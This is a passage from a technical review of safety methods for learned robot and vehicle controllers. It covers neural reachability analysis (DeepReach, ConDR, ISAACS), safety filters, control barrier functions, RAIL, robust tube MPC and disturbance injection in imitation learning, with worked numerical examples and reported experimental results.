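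Other methods avoid the grid by computing V only at the states where it is needed. For linear systems, Bansal and colleagues describe a formula that turns the computation at each state into an optimisation problem. According to Weekly and Bayen, recent methods extend this to nonlinear systems by treating the error of a linear approximation as another adversary. These methods can keep a conservative guarantee in high dimensions, but they do not map the whole tube.

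### Replacing the grid with a neural network

Bansal and Tomlin introduced DeepReach in 2021 for systems that cannot be split into smaller subsystems. It trains a neural network to estimate V from a state and a time. In each training step, the computer picks thousands of random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the variational inequality there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error, so training does not require the true values of V. The memory required depends on the size of the network instead of the number of grid points. Ciftci and colleagues used DeepReach for their quadrotor experiment, where a grid would have been too large.

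The network satisfies the equation only approximately, so the formal guarantee is lost. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that DeepReach's training penalises underestimates and overestimates of V equally, although an underestimate makes the vehicle overcautious and an overestimate can put an unsafe state outside the tube.

In the game between two aircraft, where a grid solution supplied the true values, DeepReach's estimate was too high in 34% of states in the three-dimensional version and 53% in the six-dimensional one. Most of these errors were too small to matter, and DeepReach misclassified only 0.2% and 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, respectively.

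Those few states can still cause crashes, because a vehicle that relies on the tube acts only at its edge. Givens and colleagues started aircraft in states that the grid solution had shown to be safe. Each aircraft flew straight until the learned V dropped to zero, then switched to the learned safest control. Against a pursuer with a learned worst-case strategy, 4.0% of three-dimensional runs and 9.8% of six-dimensional runs ended in a collision, compared with 21.5% and 16.0% without any intervention. An exact value function with fast enough switching would have prevented all of these collisions.

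ConDR is their attempt to make the network err on the safe side. It builds the estimate as

V(x, τ) = l(x) − τ × (a positive number from the network),

where τ is the time left until the end of the horizon. The estimate can therefore never exceed the present distance. Training then pushes the other half of the inequality past zero by a margin ε, in the direction that lowers V. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem is never above the true V and at most ετ below it. With ε = 0.02 and a horizon of 1, V is too low by at most 0.02, compared with a collision radius of 0.25. Another term in the training loss rewards the network for staying close to this solution. Without that term and the margin, it classified every state as unsafe.

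ConDR's estimate was too high in only 4% of the three-dimensional states and 0.6% of the six-dimensional ones. Collisions against the learned pursuer fell to 0.4% in three dimensions, but only to 7.8% in six. The proof applies to an exact solution that training never quite reaches, so it does not rule out these collisions.

Givens and colleagues check the trained network statistically. They sampled 200,000 combinations of state and time and found a limit on the network's error that, with 99.9% confidence, holds for 99% of such combinations. They can then enlarge the tube to allow for an error of this size. But the theorem that would guarantee the enlarged tube is safe requires the limit to hold everywhere, and the remaining 1% could lie where a vehicle needs protection.

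Their largest systems were a group of three cooperating vehicles, with nine dimensions in total, and a quadrotor with 13. Neither had an adversary, and both were too large to compare with a grid solution. The quadrotor hit its obstacle in 8.5% of runs without intervention, 8.1% with DeepReach and 5.2% with ConDR. Some of these runs may have started in states where no control could have prevented a collision.

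Formally verifying the trained network could in principle restore the guarantee. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) treats verification as necessary before anyone relies on a learned safe set, and describes alternating training with adversarial search and verification. In high dimensions, the search becomes inefficient because it can cover only a small part of the failure set.

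### Training a controller against a learned adversary

ISAACS, which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced in 2023, turns the game into a reinforcement learning problem. One network learns to control the vehicle, a second learns to disturb it, and a third estimates V from the simulated runs. This requires only a simulator, not equations. However, the controller trains only against disturbances that the second network has discovered, so success in training doesn't show that it can withstand a worse one.

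Feng and colleagues add that such training is unstable because all three networks change at once, which keeps shifting the targets each one learns from. In their test with a 13-dimensional quadrotor that had to fly through a gate, ISAACS classified about 68% of the state space as safe, yet its controller never succeeded. They ran the official code and tuned it, but they developed a competing method, so their comparison is weaker evidence than an independent one.

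Their own method keeps the simulator and makes training more stable. It starts at the end of the horizon and works backwards in short windows, freezing the networks for each window before starting the next. To find the best control, it simulates one step with each control at its maximum and minimum and compares the resulting values of V. The control network then learns these choices by imitation. The adversary learns the choices that lower V in the same way.

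For the quadrotor, Feng and colleagues certified 3.65% of the state space as safe, compared with none for either ISAACS or a version of DeepReach that also trains on MPC runs. The share is small partly because gravity makes failure unavoidable from most random starting states. In another test, which had ten dimensions, two cars had to pass each other beside a stranded vehicle. The cars failed in 286 of 100,000 simulated runs from typical starting positions at opposite ends of the road.

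The certificate is a statistical guarantee that at most 1% of the states in the certified set lead to failure, with a one in ten billion chance that this claim is wrong. Even if the guarantee holds, a vehicle that starts from 1,000 random certified states could fail ten times. A cloned policy does not visit states at random, and its errors might take it to the states that lead to failure more often than random sampling would. A certificate based on simulated runs also covers only the disturbances in those runs, while the grid method covers every disturbance within the bound.

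Feng and colleagues' largest state space had 80 dimensions and described a network with one uncontrolled member and 79 controlled ones. The network's structure let them calculate the true answer for comparison. The learned value function misclassified about 2.1% of the failing states as safe. This shows that a learned value function can handle 80 dimensions when the problem has a convenient structure, but an arbitrary vehicle with 80 state variables would be a harder problem.

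They also trained a value function for a small racing car on overhead images of 128 × 128 pixels, which is more than 16,000 numbers per input. No equation predicts the next image from the current one, so neither a grid nor DeepReach's original training would work. In 50 simulated runs of 40 seconds each, the car had no collisions when the value function could correct its controller. Without correction, about half of the runs ended in a collision. These results come without a formal guarantee, and a true failure rate of nearly 6% per run could still produce 50 runs without a collision.

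## How do known dynamics models keep a learned policy safe, and when do they fail?

A cloned policy can still enter states that engineers know are unsafe, but they can use the dynamics model that identifies those states to correct the policy's actions while it runs. They can also use the model during training to build a safer expert and better training data. Correcting actions at run time requires a good model and accurate state estimates for as long as the vehicle operates. Building a safer expert requires them only during training, but the policy must then copy the expert closely enough to be safe too.

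### Overriding the policy at the edge of the tube

The simplest safety filter leaves the policy alone until the vehicle reaches the edge of the backward reachable tube, then applies the safest control:

action = the policy's action if V(x) > 0, otherwise u*(x).

Akametalu and colleagues call this rule least restrictive because the policy may do anything inside the safe set. In the braking example, V = p − v²/8, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second may accelerate when it is 20 metres from the wall. At that speed, the filter brakes fully at 12.5 metres. If the model and the disturbance bound are right, the car never hits the wall, however bad the policy is.

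A real filter checks V only at intervals. If it checks ten times a second and the policy coasts, V can fall by about 1.3 metres between checks, so the filter has to intervene that much earlier.

Switching at the edge can also make the car's motion jerky. In calm air, full braking raises V at 2.5 metres per second, so the car leaves the edge at once and the policy regains control. If the policy accelerates again, V drops back to zero and the filter brakes again. Akametalu and colleagues warn that a vehicle can chatter between the two controllers in this way, or stall.

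### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α increases with h and α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall while it is large but not once it reaches zero. With α(h) = h, for example, h can lose at most 63% of its value in any second, so it never becomes negative.

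Among the actions that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here f describes how the vehicle moves without control, and g describes the effect of the control u. The problem is to minimise a squared distance under a linear constraint. This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second.

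For the car, V can serve as h. At 10 metres per second, with α(h) = h and an allowance for the worst gust, the filter requires no braking at 25 metres from the wall, 2 m/s² at 20 metres, 4 m/s² at 15 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 12.5 metres. If the policy already brakes at 3 m/s² when the car is 20 metres away, the filter leaves its action unchanged. With α(h) = 4h, the filter would not require braking until 15.6 metres.

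The difficult part is finding a suitable h. Suppose an engineer overestimates the brakes and chooses h = p − v²/20. At 10 m/s, this h reaches zero only 5 metres from the wall, where the condition requires 11 m/s² of braking. The car can brake at only 5 m/s², so the quadratic program has no solution and the car crashes. The definition used in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) puts no limit on the size of the control, so it would not rule out this h. A value function from reachability analysis avoids the mistake because its calculation includes the control limits, but it can be computed only for sufficiently small systems.

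### RAIL checks whole plans

Many recent imitation policies output several actions at a time. A diffusion policy, for example, produces a plan by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Jung, Anthony and colleagues (2024), in *RAIL*, check such plans before the robot executes them. The policy plans 32 steps ahead, and the robot executes only the first 8 or 16 before the next plan. While the robot executes one segment, the filter prepares the next:

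1. It predicts the state at the end of the current segment and obtains a new plan from the policy for that state.
2. It computes a volume that contains every position the robot would pass through in the next segment, and checks this volume for obstacles.
3. It searches for a backup plan that would bring the robot to a safe stop after that segment.
4. If steps 2 and 3 succeed, the robot executes the segment and the filter stores the new backup plan. Otherwise, the robot executes the backup plan stored earlier.

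The robot always has a stopping maneuver that the filter has already verified. Checking the volume the arm sweeps through, instead of separate positions, also detects collisions with thin obstacles between two time steps.

Jung and colleagues tested the filter in two simulated mazes and on a simulated arm that had to pick a can out of clutter and place it in a bin. They used a diffusion policy and ACT, another policy that outputs several actions at once. "Safe success" means finishing the task without breaking any safety rule:

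| Task and policy | Success, no filter | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, with filter | Average steps, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, diffusion | 100% | 15% | 97% | 278 and 310 |
| Large maze, diffusion | 100% | 15% | 95% | 470 and 532 |
| Can, diffusion | 78% | 58% | 68% | 723 and 1,385 |
| Can, ACT | 74% | 62% | 58% | 1,435 and 1,294 |

With the filter, there were no collisions in any of these tests. The maze results exaggerate the benefit because Jung and colleagues deliberately imposed safety rules that the training data broke, but the results still show that the policy and the model complement each other. The backup planner alone was always safe but reached the goal in only 58% and 49% of runs because it could not plan far ahead. A softer method, using a trained classifier to steer the diffusion policy away from danger, raised safe success only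 from 15% to 18%.

### Copying an expert that leaves room for error

Cosner and colleagues change the expert, so that the finished policy needs no filter. Their expert solves a quadratic program like the one above, but with a stricter condition:

∇h · (f + gu) − φ‖∇h · g‖² − a − b‖u‖ ≥ −α(h).

The three extra terms make the expert keep a safety margin. The φ term is largest where the control affects h most, which is where a wrong action by the learner does the most harm. The a and b terms account for the distance between the vehicle's state and the nearest state in the training data.

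The training data come from the edge of the safe set. The learner's actions matter most there because a vehicle must cross the edge to leave the set. In the interior, the learner can differ from the expert and accumulate errors without breaking the safety guarantee.

The theorem uses three numbers. M is the learner's largest error at any training sample, r is the largest distance from a state near the edge to a sample, and L limits how fast the learner's action can change as the state changes. If α(h) = h and φ, a and b are large enough, the vehicle never goes below

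h = −(M + Lr)² / (2φ).

With M = 0.1, L = 3, r = 0.1 and φ = 2, h can fall to −0.04. The vehicle may leave the original safe set by this much, so the engineer has to draw the set with a margin around the obstacles. Doubling the learner's errors quadruples the possible overshoot.

Cosner and colleagues trained a network with about 3.4 million parameters to control two simulated systems from images. One was an inverted pendulum that had to stay within 45 degrees of upright, and the network also received its angular velocity. The other was a car on an oval track, with images from the driver's view. The experts were built from controllers that were unsafe by themselves. Both learners stayed inside their safe sets from a grid of starting states, in runs of one second for the pendulum and three for the car. The lowest values of h were 0.028 and 0.030, respectively. The learners stayed out of the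 failure set even though their paths differed considerably from the experts'.

Cosner and colleagues chose values of φ, a and b that were probably much smaller than the theorem requires, so the car's result does not confirm the theorem. The simulations also had no delay. The method needs camera images from states all along the edge of the safe set, which are easy to render in a simulator but dangerous to collect on a road.

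The imitation gap matters here too, because the expert knew the true state while the learner had mostly images. M cannot be small if the expert acts differently in two states that look the same to the learner.

### Planning inside a tube

Robust tube MPC builds the reserve into the expert's plans. Ordinary MPC plans as if nothing will disturb the vehicle. Tube MPC plans a central path in the same way, then adds a feedback rule that pulls the vehicle back towards the path:

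u = ū + K(x − x̄),

where x̄ and ū are the planned state and action and K is a fixed gain. Engineers work out in advance how far a bounded disturbance can push the vehicle off the path despite this feedback. These possible deviations form a tube around the path. (A backward reachable tube contains states to avoid, whereas this one contains the states that the controlled vehicle may visit.) The planner keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

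Suppose a vehicle moves along a line according to

x⁺ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where x⁺ is the next position and w is the wind. With K = −0.5, the deviation e from the planned path changes by the rule e⁺ = 0.5e + w. If the deviation is at most 0.2 now, it is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 at the next step, so it never exceeds 0.2. A planner with a wall at 1.0 therefore treats the wall as if it stood at 0.8. It also keeps 0.1 of the control range free, because the feedback can need that much.

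Suppose a neural network copies this controller with an error of up to 0.05 in each action. The error acts like extra wind, so the total disturbance can reach 0.15. The tube widens to 0.3, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.3, and the planner has to treat the wall as if it stood at 0.7.

The guarantee requires a bound on the learner's worst error, which an average test loss does not provide. A learner that errs by 0.01 in 99% of states and by 0.5 in the other 1% has an average error of about 0.015, well below 0.05. But if the vehicle is exactly on a path that runs at 0.7 and the learner makes one of its large errors towards the wall, the vehicle lands at 1.2, beyond the wall, even without wind.

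Closely spaced samples can bound the learner's error at every state. Suppose the error is at most 0.02 at each sample, every state is within 0.02 of a sample, and the error changes by at most 1.5 per unit of distance. The error then cannot exceed 0.02 + 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.05. Covering positions from −1 to 1 this closely takes 50 samples. Because of the curse of dimensionality, the same spacing across eight dimensions takes about 39 trillion. Cosner and colleagues also acknowledge that finding exact limits on how fast the functions involved change may be impractical.

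### Training data from the tube

The tube also indicates which states the training data should cover. Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, and Tagliabue and How (2023), in a longer study, *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, record a flight and then add states from the tube around it. The feedback rule gives the expert's action in each added state without a new plan, so the learner gets examples of recoveries that the vehicle never performed. In the example above, if the vehicle should be at 0.5 and the planned action is 0.1, the rule gives an action of 0 at position 0.7 and 0.2 at position 0.3.

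Their quadrotor model has eight state variables. For each moment of the flight they approximate the tube with an eight-dimensional box and add either its 256 corners or the centres of its 16 faces. The main simulated test was a seven-second figure-eight flight in wind with a force of 25% to 30% of the quadrotor's weight. Apart from the versions with random wind in training, all methods collected their demonstrations in still air. Success meant never breaking a limit on the state, such as the edge of the flight space:

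| Training method | Success in wind | Demonstrations before success first reached 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0% | never |
| DAgger | 97.6% | never |
| Cloning, random wind in training | 98.7% | 15 |
| DAgger, random wind in training | 99.1% | 20 |
| Cloning, samples from a region 5% the size of the tube | 53.5% | never |
| Cloning, 16 samples from the full tube | 99.9% | 1 |
| Cloning, 256 samples from the full tube | 100% | 1 |

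The comparison with the small region shows that the extra samples have to reach as far as the wind can push the vehicle, not just cover the area close to the path. The 256 corners brought little further benefit, and with DAgger, training on them took 114 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for the 16 face centres.

The policy also worked on a real quadrotor after training on a single simulated flight. It followed a figure-eight at up to 3 metres per second while three leaf blowers pushed it off course. In the earlier study, the network computed an action on a laptop in 0.25 milliseconds, compared with 55.3 for MPC. Speed was the original reason for replacing MPC with a network. A version for nonlinear dynamics learned a full flip from two demonstrations in less than 100 seconds of training.

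These results show strong data efficiency, but the trained network does not inherit the full guarantee of tube MPC. Tagliabue and How count the network's errors among the disturbances and assume that the total stays within the bound. They also estimate the tube by simulating random disturbances, which can miss the worst case. In the one-dimensional example, the deviation gets close to 0.2 only after several consecutive strong pushes in the same direction, so simulating random wind would underestimate the tube's width. They also omit the usual constraint on where each plan must end and rely on a long planning horizon to keep the expert from reaching a state with no feasible plan.

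### Wrong dynamics and delays

A filter that acts at the edge of the safe set leaves no margin, so even small model errors matter. Akametalu and colleagues showed this with a real quadrotor flying vertically indoors. They cut the assumed bound on unmodelled forces to a tenth of its previous value and flew the quadrotor with a least restrictive filter. It left its computed safe set several times and hit the ground twice.

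Ignoring delays is a common modelling error. Suppose 0.3 seconds pass between the filter's command and the moment the brakes act. At 10 metres per second the car covers 3 metres before braking, so it needs 15.5 metres to stop in the worst gust. Reachability analysis that ignores the delay certifies the car as safe 12.5 metres from the wall. If the filter waits until then, the car has only 9.5 metres left when the brakes act, and it hits the wall at about 5 metres per second. It would crash even in still air, where it needs 10 metres to stop once the brakes act.

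Engineers can model a delay they know about. Akametalu and colleagues' quadrotor model had a third state variable for the rotor speed, which lagged 0.15 seconds behind the command. This makes the model more accurate but adds a dimension to the grid. Jung and colleagues predict the state in which each plan will begin and check the plan from there. On a real arm moving a bottle among wine glasses, their filter took about 0.42 seconds per plan, but the prediction let it run while the arm moved.

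RAIL's volume check also depends on a bound on each joint's acceleration, which Jung and colleagues set slightly above the highest acceleration in the demonstrations. If a joint exceeds this bound, the arm can leave the volume that the filter checked.

### State estimates from cameras

A filter evaluates V or h at the state it receives, but a cloned policy often runs on a vehicle that has only a camera to estimate its position. RAIL's formal guarantee assumes that the filter receives the true state of the robot and the objects. In the bottle experiment, printed markers helped a camera locate the obstacles, but a real road hazard such as a fallen tree would not have markers.

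Tube MPC can allow for estimation errors if they have a known limit. Suppose the position estimate in the one-dimensional example is off by up to 0.04. The feedback multiplies this error by 0.5, which adds at most 0.02 to the disturbance and widens the tube from 0.2 to 0.24.

Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Tube-NeRF*, use this principle to train a quadrotor that finds its horizontal position from camera images and gets its height, orientation and velocity from other sensors. The added training states need images as well as actions, so Tagliabue and How build a NeRF, a neural network that reconstructs a scene from photographs and can render it from new viewpoints. They use the widened tube to choose the viewpoints, and add real photographs taken inside the tube. In simulation, the method needed about one eightieth as many demonstrations as existing methods and half the training time. The real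 quadrotor completed more than 30 flights with policies each trained on one demonstration.

The bound on the camera error comes from measurements or from prior knowledge of the position estimator. This bound may hold in a laboratory, but glare, fog or similar-looking walls can cause errors of several metres, which are too large for a tube of practical width to cover. Tagliabue and How also assume that the network reacts to image noise roughly as the expert's state estimator does.

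### Dangers missing from the failure set

A filter protects only against failures that someone has specified. Jung and colleagues had to exclude contact between the gripper and the can from the list of collisions so that the arm could pick the can up. They counted collisions between the can and its surroundings only while the arm was placing it. Their real-world test assumed that all obstacles stay still, so the guarantee would not apply if someone moved a wine glass into the arm's path.

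The backup plan also assumes that stopping is safe. This is true for a robot arm on a table, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. For such vehicles, the engineer has to define another state that is safe to remain in, such as waiting on the hard shoulder or flying a holding pattern, and verify that the vehicle can reach it.

### Safe but unable to finish

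A disturbance bound that is too large can make the task impossible to plan. With |w| ≤ 0.5 in the one-dimensional example, the tube would extend 1.0 to each side. The planner would then treat the wall at 1.0 as if it stood at 0, so it could not plan any movement towards the wall for a vehicle that starts at 0.

Even with an accurate model, a filter can keep the vehicle safe while the policy never completes its task. On the can task, the filter lowered ACT's overall success from 74% to 58% and its safe success from 62% to 58%. Some unfiltered successes depended on pushing the clutter aside, which the filter does not allow. With the diffusion policy, the filter almost doubled the average number of steps because the policy kept generating plans that the filter rejected.

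The filter's effect on safe success varied between policies. Jung and colleagues trained eight versions of each type. All eight diffusion policies that replanned every 8 steps improved, by 4 to 16 percentage points. The ACT policies that replanned every 16 steps lost 7.2 points on average, and one lost 18. The policies that did best without the filter sometimes lost the most, because their success had depended on breaking the safety rules.

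Interventions also cause covariate shift. If every demonstration shows an arm moving smoothly to the can, an arm that the filter has stopped halfway is in a state missing from the training data. A diffusion policy samples a new plan each time, so one may eventually pass the check, as in an episode that Jung and colleagues describe, but a deterministic policy that receives the same image after every stop generates the same unsafe plan every time.

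Akametalu and colleagues reduce such conflicts by training a learner through trial and error with a penalty that grows as V approaches zero. In a simulation of a cart that had to swing a pole upright on a short track, the penalty reduced the filter's interventions and the learner learned the task sooner. Behaviour cloning has no reward to add this penalty to. An engineer could train the clone on the filter's corrections, but these would only teach it how to avoid the obstacle, not how to complete the task afterwards.

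### Learning the disturbance bound

Akametalu and colleagues proposed in 2014 to estimate the disturbance bound from measurements instead of guessing it. At each moment, they subtract the acceleration the model predicts from the observed acceleration and treat the difference as the disturbance in that state. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown function from scattered measurements, then gives an expected disturbance and a standard deviation for every state. They set the bound at the expected value plus or minus two standard deviations and recompute the safe set.

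The safe set can then grow where the measured disturbance is small. But the first learned bound may be wrong where the vehicle has rarely been, so the filter keeps comparing the measured disturbance with the bound in flight. If the measurement comes too close to the bound, the filter shrinks the safe set to the states that are at least as safe as the current one, and applies the safest control at the new edge. The vehicle stays safe if the bound is correct along the edge of at least one of the smaller sets it can still fall back on.

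In the quadrotor tests, a first flight with a cautious bound produced a learned safe set that was too large. Five seconds into the second flight, the measured disturbance approached the learned bound, and the filter shrank the set before anything went wrong. Data from this flight produced a third set, between the first two in size. With the bound that was ten times too small, the quadrotor hit the ground twice without this check and not at all with it. The model in that test was wrong everywhere, so the guarantee did not apply, and the quadrotor retreated to the safest height it had computed until it had a better model.

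This approach gives a probability of safety instead of a guarantee against every disturbance within a fixed bound. A bound of two standard deviations has a 95.5% chance of containing the true disturbance in each state, so the disturbance would lie outside the bound in about 45 of 1,000 unrelated states. Three standard deviations would reduce this to about 3 but make the safe set smaller. The method also assumes that the disturbance depends only on the state, so it can learn that air pushes a quadrotor upwards near the floor, but not that a gust will arrive at a certain moment. The calculation time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so Akametalu and colleagues update the model in batches between flights.

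### Filters that learn the model

A Gaussian process corrects equations that an engineer has already written, but engineers usually have no equations for a camera image or a bag of sweets that might spill. Since 2025, researchers have therefore also built safety filters on learned world models, which are neural networks that predict how a robot's observations will change after an action.

In a latent world model, one network compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, and another predicts the next list from the current one and the action. A classifier trained on labelled images recognises failures such as a spill. Reinforcement learning can then estimate V by trying out actions in the predicted future, and the filter overrides the policy when V gets low, as it does with a known model. This lets engineers include failures that nobody knows how to define by position and speed.

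Tests can provide evidence that such a filter keeps the real vehicle safe, but they can't guarantee it. The filter's value function may be accurate for the predicted world, but the predictions can be wrong, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. Small errors also add up. If each predicted step is off by a centimetre in the same direction, a prediction 50 steps ahead is off by half a metre. The filter can treat disagreement between several world models as a warning, but the models may all make the same wrong prediction. To learn to recognise failures or near-failures, the classifier also needs examples of them, which someone has to collect on a real robot or in a simulator.

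A camera-based filter cannot detect the fallen tree behind the crest any better than the learner can. It could still slow the car at every crest if its training data included enough crests with obstacles behind them.

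## How does injecting disturbances into demonstrations work, and what does it still need?

Disturbance injection records recoveries without letting the learner drive. The expert demonstrates the task while software adds a disturbance to each action, so the vehicle does not quite do what the expert intended and the expert has to correct the result. One time step works as follows:

1. The expert observes state x and chooses the action π*(x).
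2. The software chooses a disturbance d.
3. The vehicle executes π*(x) + d.
4. The software stores x together with π*(x), leaving out d.

Suppose a driver holds the wheel straight in the centre of the lane and the software adds three degrees to the left. The recorded action is the driver's, which is still correct for that position. A moment later the car is 20 centimetres off centre, and the driver steers two degrees to the right. The recording now includes an off-centre state and the correct response to it. The driver also sees how the car reacts to the correction, unlike an expert who only labels states in DAgger.

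If the software stored the executed action instead of the intended one, the learner would copy the disturbances too. Random disturbances average out only with a lot of data, and disturbances that always point towards an obstacle would teach the learner to steer into it. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. With disturbances of about 0.4 in each action component, on a scale from −1 to 1, training on the executed actions severely harmed performance, while training on the intended actions improved it.

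### How DART chooses the noise

The expert will visit roughly the same states as the finished learner if the disturbances resemble the learner's errors. DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories), which Laskey and colleagues introduced in 2017, derives its noise from this idea. Let each step's error lie between 0 and 1, and let a run last T steps. Then

|error on disturbed demonstrations − error on the learner's own runs| ≤ T √(KL / 2).

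Both errors are the learner's expected totals over a run. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution of the learner's runs differs from that of the disturbed demonstrations. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the learner does things that the demonstrations could never contain.

In the proof, a run's total error lies between 0 and T, so its average can differ between two sets of runs by at most T times the largest difference in the probability of any event. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference in probability to √(KL/2). Without noise, a deterministic expert always takes the same action in a given state, so any chance that the learner takes a different one makes KL infinite and the bound useless.

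The KL divergence compares the probability of each of the learner's runs under the learner and under the disturbed expert. The vehicle responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, so the dynamics cancel. The only remaining term that depends on the noise is the probability that the disturbed expert takes the learner's action, so DART minimises the divergence by choosing the noise that makes the learner's actions as likely as possible under the disturbed expert.

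For a single action with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, this means minimising the average of

ln σ + e² / (2σ²),

where e is the learner's action minus the expert's. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ² = the average of e². For several actions at once, the solution is the covariance matrix

Σ̂ = average of e eᵀ.

Suppose the learner's errors in steering and throttle are (0.2, 0.1) in half of the states and (−0.2, −0.1) in the other half. The covariance matrix has variances of 0.04 and 0.01 and a covariance of 0.02, so the software disturbs the steering twice as strongly as the throttle and always in the same direction. If the actions are discrete, the software instead replaces the expert's action with a different, randomly chosen one, as often as the learner disagrees with the expert.

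DART takes the average over the expert's runs because the learner's own runs, which the average should strictly cover, do not exist until training is finished. The engineer collects a batch of demonstrations, trains a learner, measures its errors on held-out demonstrations, updates the noise and collects the next batch.

Errors on the expert's states usually understate the errors that the learner will make on its own. DART therefore rescales the noise to α, the engineer's estimate of the learner's final total squared error:

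Σ = α / (T tr Σ̂) × Σ̂.

Here tr Σ̂ is the sum of the variances. If this sum is 0.05 and T is 100, the unscaled noise simulates a total error of 5. An engineer who expects a total error of 15 multiplies the variances by 3, which makes a typical push about 1.7 times as large.

α is a guess, and Laskey and colleagues left the noise unscaled for their simulated walking robots. When four people taught a real robot to clear a path to a bottle in a cupboard, they tried multiplying the variances by 3 and by 6. The resulting policies succeeded in 79% and 72% of tests, compared with 49% for behaviour cloning. The larger noise may have been too much for the people, although with only 20 tests per policy the seven-point difference could be chance.

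The bound shows which noise to prefer but does not guarantee a small error. It is finite only if the learner's actions are somewhat random. If the spread of those actions around their mean equals the learner's typical error, the best possible Gaussian noise gives a bound of about 416 for 100 steps, although the total error cannot exceed 100.

### Several good actions, and demonstrations of mixed quality

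DART assumes that each state has one right action. If a robot arm has to sweep two boxes off a table, the expert may start with either. A learner that outputs one action averages the two and moves between the boxes. The averaging also distorts the noise that DART injects. If the expert moves at −0.3 or +0.3 and the learner at 0, every error is 0.3, so DART injects noise of this size even if the expert repeats each movement exactly.

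*Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (Sasaki et al., 2021) solves this with a policy made up of several functions, up to five in its experiments. Each function is a Gaussian process and represents one way of doing the task. The training algorithm estimates which function each recorded action belongs to, fits the functions, and sets the noise to match the remaining spread of actions around them. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. In the example, one function settles near −0.3 and the other near +0.3, and the noise shrinks to match the smaller spread around them.

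With a human expert and a real arm, this policy succeeded in 91% of 100 tests when trained with disturbances and 51% when trained without them. Policies that output a single action succeeded in only 18% with disturbances and 7% without. In the simulated experiments, Oh and colleagues discarded and repeated any demonstration in which the expert did not clear the table. Failed demonstrations do little harm with boxes, but with a vehicle they may be crashes.

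Poor demonstrations cause a similar problem. If one run calls for a command of 1.0 and a worse one for 0.4, the learner averages them to 0.7 and misses both by 0.3, however much data it receives. Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues (2022) found in *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* that DART's noise kept growing when demonstrations varied in quality like this. Their simulated excavator dug to the right depth in half of the demonstrations and too shallowly in the rest, and with DART it began to oscillate and drift.

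They weight each run by how much soil it moved, both when training the policy and when setting the noise. If the good run in the example counts nine times as much as the poor one, the learner settles at 0.94 and its typical weighted error falls from 0.3 to 0.18. With this weighting, the noise levelled off in the simulation. Discarding the poor runs also led to a good policy, but more slowly because fewer demonstrations remained. On a scale-model excavator, the weighted method matched the good demonstrations, though the experiment had only two operators and tested each policy three times. Unlike plain imitation, weighting requires a measure of success.

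### When random noise is enough

If a system may be unstable, no algorithm that learns only from the expert's ordinary runs can rule out the exponential error growth that Simchowitz and colleagues described. Suppose a vehicle's offset x from its path doubles at every step without control:

x⁺ = 2x + u.

The expert applies u = −1.5x, which halves the offset x at each step. A learner that applies u = −0.9x instead makes the offset grow by 10% per step, so an offset of 0.001 becomes about 14 after 100 steps. Ordinary demonstrations barely show this mistake because the expert soon brings x close to zero, where the two actions are nearly the same. At x = 0.001, they differ by only 0.0006.

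Suppose the software adds random pushes of up to 0.1. The offset then varies by about 0.07, and the two actions typically differ by about 0.04. The learner's mistake is nearly 70 times as large in the training data as without the pushes, so ordinary supervised learning can correct it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this works in general under three conditions. The expert must be able to recover, in the sense that the effects of small pushes die out exponentially while the expert is in control. The dynamics and the policies must be smooth, without sudden jumps or kinks. The noise must also stay below a limit that depends on how strongly they curve. If half of the runs are disturbed and half are not, then

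D ≤ constant × T × E / σ².

D is the expected squared deviation from the expert's states and actions, capped at 1 per step and summed over the run. E is the learner's squared action error on the mixed demonstrations, and σ is the size of the noise. For a given E, the deviation grows at most linearly with T instead of exponentially. Halving σ quadruples the bound, because smaller disturbances provide less information about the learner's mistakes.

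The noise can have the same size in every direction and never needs adjusting to the learner. Errors and noise both reach the vehicle through its controls, so the noise moves the vehicle furthest in the directions in which errors grow fastest. Laskey and colleagues found that equal noise in all directions led to unsafe policies, but their noise had a standard deviation of 1 in every action component, much larger than the pushes of about 0.4 that worked on HalfCheetah. They also started with at most one undisturbed demonstration.

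The undisturbed runs matter because pushes in opposite directions do not always cancel. If part of the vehicle's response depends on the square of the disturbance, pushes of +0.1 and −0.1 both add 0.01. The disturbed runs then centre on a slightly different path from the expert's. Zhang and colleagues construct two experts that a learner can distinguish from a single undisturbed run, but usually cannot distinguish from disturbed runs when there are many action dimensions. In practice, the share of undisturbed runs made little difference on HalfCheetah once there were enough disturbed ones.

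A small D also limits crashes if the expert stays far from the failure set. Suppose D is 0.01 and the expert never comes within 0.5 units of that set. A crash then requires a deviation of at least 0.5, which adds at least 0.5² = 0.25 to the run's total, so at most 0.01/0.25 = 4% of runs can crash. But the theorem's constant is unknown for most real vehicles, so engineers cannot calculate this bound in advance. The smoothness condition also excludes many real systems. A car's motion is not smooth when it drives off a kerb, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that MPC experts do not strictly satisfy the condition either.

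### Action chunking for systems that are stable by themselves

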